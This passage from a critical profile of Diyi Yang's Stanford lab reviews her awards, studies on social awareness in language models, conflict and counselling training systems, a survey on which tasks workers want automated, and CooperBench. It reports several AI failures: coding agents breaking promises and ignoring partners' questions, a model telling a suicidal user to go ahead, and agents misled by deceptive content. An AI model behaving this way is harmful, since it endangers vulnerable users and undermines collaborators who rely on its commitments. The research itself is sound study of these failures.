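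Some of the successes are questionable too. One person wished for $1,000 because of worries about rent, bills and food, and BART rewrote this as a need to learn to manage money better. The team presented this as a good example of the growth strategy, though the rewrite makes poverty sound like a lack of skill. They warned that fake positivity may do harm, but did not test whether the rewrites made anyone feel better. Two years later, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Positive Text Reframing under Multi-strategy Optimization*, still considered the task a significant challenge. They trained models with separate rewards for being positive and for preserving the content.

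### Fellowships, grants and prizes

Most of Yang's awards are for early-career researchers. The committees judge a person's record and plans and do not normally repeat experiments, so the awards are good evidence that senior researchers think highly of her work but weak evidence that a particular result is right. The awards also aren't independent, since a later committee can see earlier ones on a candidate's CV.

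In 2021, Yang received a Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship, which supports early-career professors in the Americas for two years. She was one of five recipients that year and the third ever from Georgia Tech. The VALUE paper and the positive reframing paper both acknowledge support from the fellowship.

Yang received a CAREER award in 2022 from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine. CAREER awards are five-year grants for assistant professors without tenure (Langner, 2023, *Chemistry, Chaos, Peptides, and (Infinite) Problems*). They go to people who combine outstanding research with teaching, according to UNC-Chapel Hill (2021). Snigdha Chaturvedi, a researcher there, received $549,700 for work on the social side of language.

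Yang received a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2024. Other scientists nominate candidates in seven fields, including computer science, and panels of senior scholars choose the fellows for their achievements, creativity and potential to become leaders, according to Stanford. The fellowship provides $75,000 over two years for research expenses.

The Young Investigator award from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) is larger, typically $750,000 over three years, and pays for students, postdoctoral researchers and equipment. Applicants propose research that could help the Navy and Marine Corps. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, and an older version of Yang's Stanford page date her award to 2023, but her current page gives 2024. ONR's *Best and Brightest* (2023) announced the 2024 class on 28 September 2023, which probably explains the difference. ONR chose the 24 members of that class from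 more than 220 applicants.

Yang has also received early-career honours from the engineering association IEEE (2020), Intel and Samsung (both 2021), and the social media research conference ICWSM (2023), and became a Kavli Fellow of the US National Academy of Sciences in 2023. Her paper awards, which recognise finished work rather than promise, include several honourable mentions at HCI conferences and a 2022 Outstanding Paper award from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ACL award was apparently for the paper on positive reframing, which Potts called a best paper winner.

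## What has the lab done since it moved to Stanford?

Yang moved the lab to Stanford in September 2022, partly because the NLP group was friendly. A month before the move, she told Potts that the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) also matched her beliefs about what AI should and shouldn't do. She expected to work more with people from other fields, and she liked being near Silicon Valley. The collaboration she hoped for seems to have happened, as five of the eight doctoral students on the SALT Lab's current page have a second adviser, and Potts is one of those advisers.

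Yang also told Potts that she planned two new courses, one on computational social science and one on human-centred NLP, which would cover subjects such as fairness, privacy and design around users' needs. She was teaching human-centred NLP by May 2023, and it is on the timetable for every year since 2024–25. Stanford's course list, which goes back to 2023–24, lists the computational social science course only in spring 2024. For 2026–27, Yang is scheduled to teach human-centred NLP, NLP with deep learning, and a new course called Engineering AI Agents.

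Her other plan was to do more "translational" research, by which she meant turning work on people's real problems into systems they can use, where possible. Her main example was mental health. The lab was already working on software to help people support one another in peer therapy, though she wondered whether those people needed it. The best-documented result is software that trains supporters.

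### One cause for many failures?

Yang and colleagues set out the argument behind the lab's work in their 2024 position paper, *The Call for Socially Aware Language Technologies*. Language models reproduce stereotypes, serve some groups of users worse than others, and sometimes give hurtful replies, in the worst case telling a suicidal user to go ahead. Researchers usually treat these as separate problems, but the paper argues that many of them have a common core, the systems' lack of awareness of the social setting in which people use language.

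The paper defines socially aware language technologies as work that helps systems understand the social setting of what people say or write, along with the views and feelings they express. It divides this awareness into three layers. The innermost is the seven social factors from the 2021 paper, such as who is speaking and to whom. The second is social interaction, or how an exchange develops and the people in it affect one another. The third is social implication, the system's effects on society. For a program that drafts replies in a cancer support group, the first layer would include whether the reader is a newcomer, the second whether members trust a reply from a machine, and the third what happens to the group if members stop writing to each other.

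LLMs already do well on some tests of social understanding, but Yang and colleagues don't accept this as proof of awareness. They argue that a person passes a test about other people's beliefs by working out what those people think, whereas a model generates likely words. This argument is not very convincing on its own, because a user needs a suitable reply and may not care how the model arrived at it. They also point out, more convincingly, that models have answered personality questionnaires inconsistently, which suggests that a good score on one test may not carry over to a real conversation.

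The paper's biggest problem is that "social awareness" covers so much. If biased translations, rude chatbots and lost jobs all count as failures of awareness, it is hard to imagine a failure that would count against the theory. The paper has no experiments, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating social awareness in a system remains difficult. Some of the failures also have simpler explanations. In the lab's own VALUE study, the problem was missing data. Training a model on African American English as well as standard English narrowed the gap between them, although this told the model nothing about who was speaking. Yang and colleagues could reply that designers who think about speakers will notice when data is missing, and they do want designers to be socially aware too. But then the failure comes from the designers' oversight rather than from an ability the model lacks.

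Successful socially aware systems would create new risks. They may need more personal information, and the paper warns that people could use them to manipulate others or spread misinformation. The lab has also shown that persuasion and deceptive content can mislead models and agents themselves.

### Practising difficult conversations

The lab's training systems follow a plan that Yang calls "AI Partner and AI Mentor". The learner talks to a simulated person, and a second part of the system comments on how the conversation is going. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) applied this to conflicts such as a quarrel with a flatmate or an angry customer.

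Their theory comes from research on disputes. People in a conflict can appeal to interests ("you've been really busy lately, so let's work this out"), to rights ("company policy doesn't allow that") or to power ("I'll tell everyone"). Threats tend to provoke more threats, so experts teach people to keep returning to interests. The full scheme has eight strategies, of which four are cooperative, two are neutral and two are competitive.

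An ordinary LLM is a poor opponent because it gives in too quickly. Rehearsal, which ran on GPT-4, therefore works in steps. It first chooses the simulated person's next strategy from the eight, then estimates how close the conflict is to a resolution, and then writes the message. It also shows the learner alternative replies, with a score for each. In the paper's example, a customer threatens to call the manager and the employee criticises the customer's tone. After seeing the alternatives, the employee asks why the customer is angry.

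Two evaluators ranked replies from this method, plain GPT-4 and two partial versions of the method by realism, without knowing which system had produced each reply. On a scale where 1 means always ranked first, the full method scored 0.58 in the first three turns and plain GPT-4 scored 0.60. In the last three messages, the scores were 0.82 and 0.29. The extra steps made no real difference at the start, but they kept the simulated person from giving in as the argument went on.

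The team then tested whether practice changed what people do. It recruited 40 adults online and split them into two groups of 20. Everyone got a four-minute video and a written summary of the strategies, and one group also practised three conflicts with Rehearsal. Each participant then had a ten-turn text argument with a researcher who did not know the participant's group. The table gives the average number of times participants used each strategy.

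| Strategy | Video and summary only | With Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Proposing a solution | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Power | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Rights | 0.5 | about 0 |

These are large differences for at most 25 minutes of training. The groups did about equally well on a quiz about the strategies, so the practice seems to have improved people's behavior more than their knowledge. One participant in the group without Rehearsal wrote that the strategies were easy to read about but much harder to stick to.

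However, the study compared practice with no practice, so it doesn't show whether a simulated opponent is better than a friend with a script, or how much of the gain came from spending longer on the subject. The final test also resembled the training, because the researcher, much like the simulated opponents, opened with a competitive strategy, retaliated against threats and gave way after repeated cooperation. Participants took the test straight after training, and nobody checked whether they later handled their own conflicts better.

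CARE, a related system from the lab, lets novice counsellors practise with AI patients and get advice from an AI mentor. It is the clearest continuation of the plan Yang announced in 2022. Louie and Yang also tested this kind of training in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), randomly assigning 94 novice counsellors to practise with simulated patients, with or without feedback.

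The group with feedback got better at asking questions and at reflections, in which a counsellor restates what the client has said. The group without feedback did not improve on these skills, and its empathy declined. In interviews, its members still tended to look for solutions when they should have been listening. This suggests that a realistic chatbot alone may not be enough for training. Both groups practised with AI, so the experiment doesn't show how the system compares with a human supervisor.

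### Whose preferences count?

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with alignment, which adjusts the model to produce answers that people prefer. In *Human-Centered Natural Language Processing Will Produce More Inclusive Technologies*, a Stanford HAI interview from May 2023, Yang asked, "who is the human?" She wanted to know which cultures and groups supply the preferences, and whose should take priority when people disagree.

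The lab studied this problem in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. Yang told Stanford in 2024 that the work showed existing LLMs often lean toward Western-centric values, with unintended consequences for how they represent the rest of the world. A model could become more helpful to the people whose preferences it was trained on and less suitable for others, and an average helpfulness score might not reveal this.

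Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked which parts of their jobs workers want to hand over to AI. Between January and May 2025, the team surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on a computer. The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Participants first talked about their work and considered whether they enjoyed each task and feared losing their job. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do each task, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well agents could do each task.

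For 46.1% of the tasks, the workers' average rating was above 3, the midpoint. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Opinions differed a lot between sectors. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks got a positive average. Some workers in that sector welcomed help with organising their work but did not want AI to create the content.

The team combined the two sets of ratings into four zones:

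| Zone | Workers want automation | Agents are capable |
|---|---|---|
| Green light | Yes | Yes |
| Red light | No | Yes |
| Research opportunity | Yes | Not yet |
| Low priority | No | Not yet |

Workers' wishes and agents' abilities were only weakly correlated (0.17, where 1 is a perfect match). To see where investment goes, the team used an LLM to match start-ups funded by Y Combinator with the tasks. The team found 41% of the matches in the red light and low priority zones and called this a critical mismatch. That seems too strong, because the average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the zones. The start-ups appear to ignore what workers want rather than go against it.

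Shao and colleagues also asked how much people should stay involved. Their scale runs from H1, where an agent does the whole task alone, to H5, where it can't function without continuous human involvement. H3, an equal partnership, was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9% and a lower one for the remaining quarter.

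The paper presents these as the levels workers desire, but the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed" to do the task effectively. Someone who doubted AI's abilities would therefore also have chosen a high level. If the high levels reflect such doubts rather than a wish to stay in charge, they may fall as agents improve.

The results for single tasks are also rough. The survey collected 7,016 ratings before the team removed occupations with too few participants, so each task has at most about eight. The experts agreed only moderately, and their ratings describe the agents of early 2025. The experts put computer programmers mostly at H1 and mathematicians at H5, one of only two occupations there, a judgement that has not held up well. The workers' answers about what they enjoy and what they would gladly give up have probably held up better.

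### Can agents work as a team?

To be partners with people, agents need to coordinate with others. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two coding agents can work together. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents get the same code and each has to add a different feature. They work on separate copies but can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the agents' changes and run the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

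The researchers wrote a joint solution for each group of features to prove that the features are compatible. But the features often involve the same lines of code, so two programmers who don't talk are likely to make conflicting changes. The tasks come from 34 groups of features. Every pair within a group is a task, so a group of six gives 15 tasks.

Working in pairs, agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. Exchanging messages reduced conflicts between their changes but did not raise the success rate. The agents sent vague or late messages, left questions unanswered and broke promises. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that warned its partner that adding a certain section would cause a conflict. The partner said it would add the complete section,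 and did so.

The single agent had the advantage of reading the descriptions of both features, while each member of a pair saw only its own and had to learn about the other through messages. Part of the gap might come from splitting up the work, which would slow down people too. In the version for the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues reported that pairs of human developers working under the same constraints solved nine out of ten tasks, compared with three out of ten for the agents. Even when each agent could add its own feature alone, the best models failed as a pair about half the time.

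Yang told Stanford HAI that "social intelligence – not coding skill – is the key bottleneck for AI collaboration". The human result and the broken promises support her claim, and they give the 2024 position paper some of the evidence it lacked. But the October version also found that agents had trouble using version control, the tools programmers use to track and combine their changes. Better training in this technical skill might close part of the gap without making the agents more social. The scores are also for 2025 models, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

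The team thinks the problem is solvable. It recommends training agents with rewards for coordination and giving them ways to check that a partner has kept its promises. A few pairs of agents divided up the work or negotiated successfully, so developers would have some good examples to reinforce.

### Her public roles and views on AI

Yang was a program chair of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. It took place in Rio de Janeiro from 23 to 27 April, according to Stanford Linguistics' *Stanford linguists at ICLR 2026*. Program chairs oversee the review and selection of papers, so she had a part in decisions well beyond her own specialty. Schmidt Sciences lists her in its programme on the science of trustworthy AI, and her Stanford page lists a Best Social Impact Paper award from ACL in 2024.

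In her interviews, Yang mostly discusses harms that AI systems already cause, and how to involve the people affected. In 2022, Potts asked her about the dangers of models that learn by interacting with people. She agreed that they could pick up bad behaviour and wanted designers to plan which actions to reward and which to prevent. In 2023, she told Stanford HAI that accuracy should not be the only goal, citing an Amazon recruiting tool that was biased against women. A year later, she told Stanford that developers must deal with bias, risks and the neglect of human factors before LLMs can do more good.

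She is optimistic about AI that helps people do more instead of replacing them. In the 2024 interview she hoped that humans and AI would together reach "greater collective intelligence" in education, healthcare and the workplace. Her current Stanford page gives a similar aim for research, work and well-being. Collaborative Gym, an earlier project from the lab, provides some evidence for this hope. Shao and colleagues report that people and agents together could do better on certain tasks than agents working alone, even when the agents could finish the tasks themselves. The advantage may shrink as agents improve, though, and the workers' preference for partnership does not show that partnership would produce better work.

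None of these interviews contains a position on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate it.
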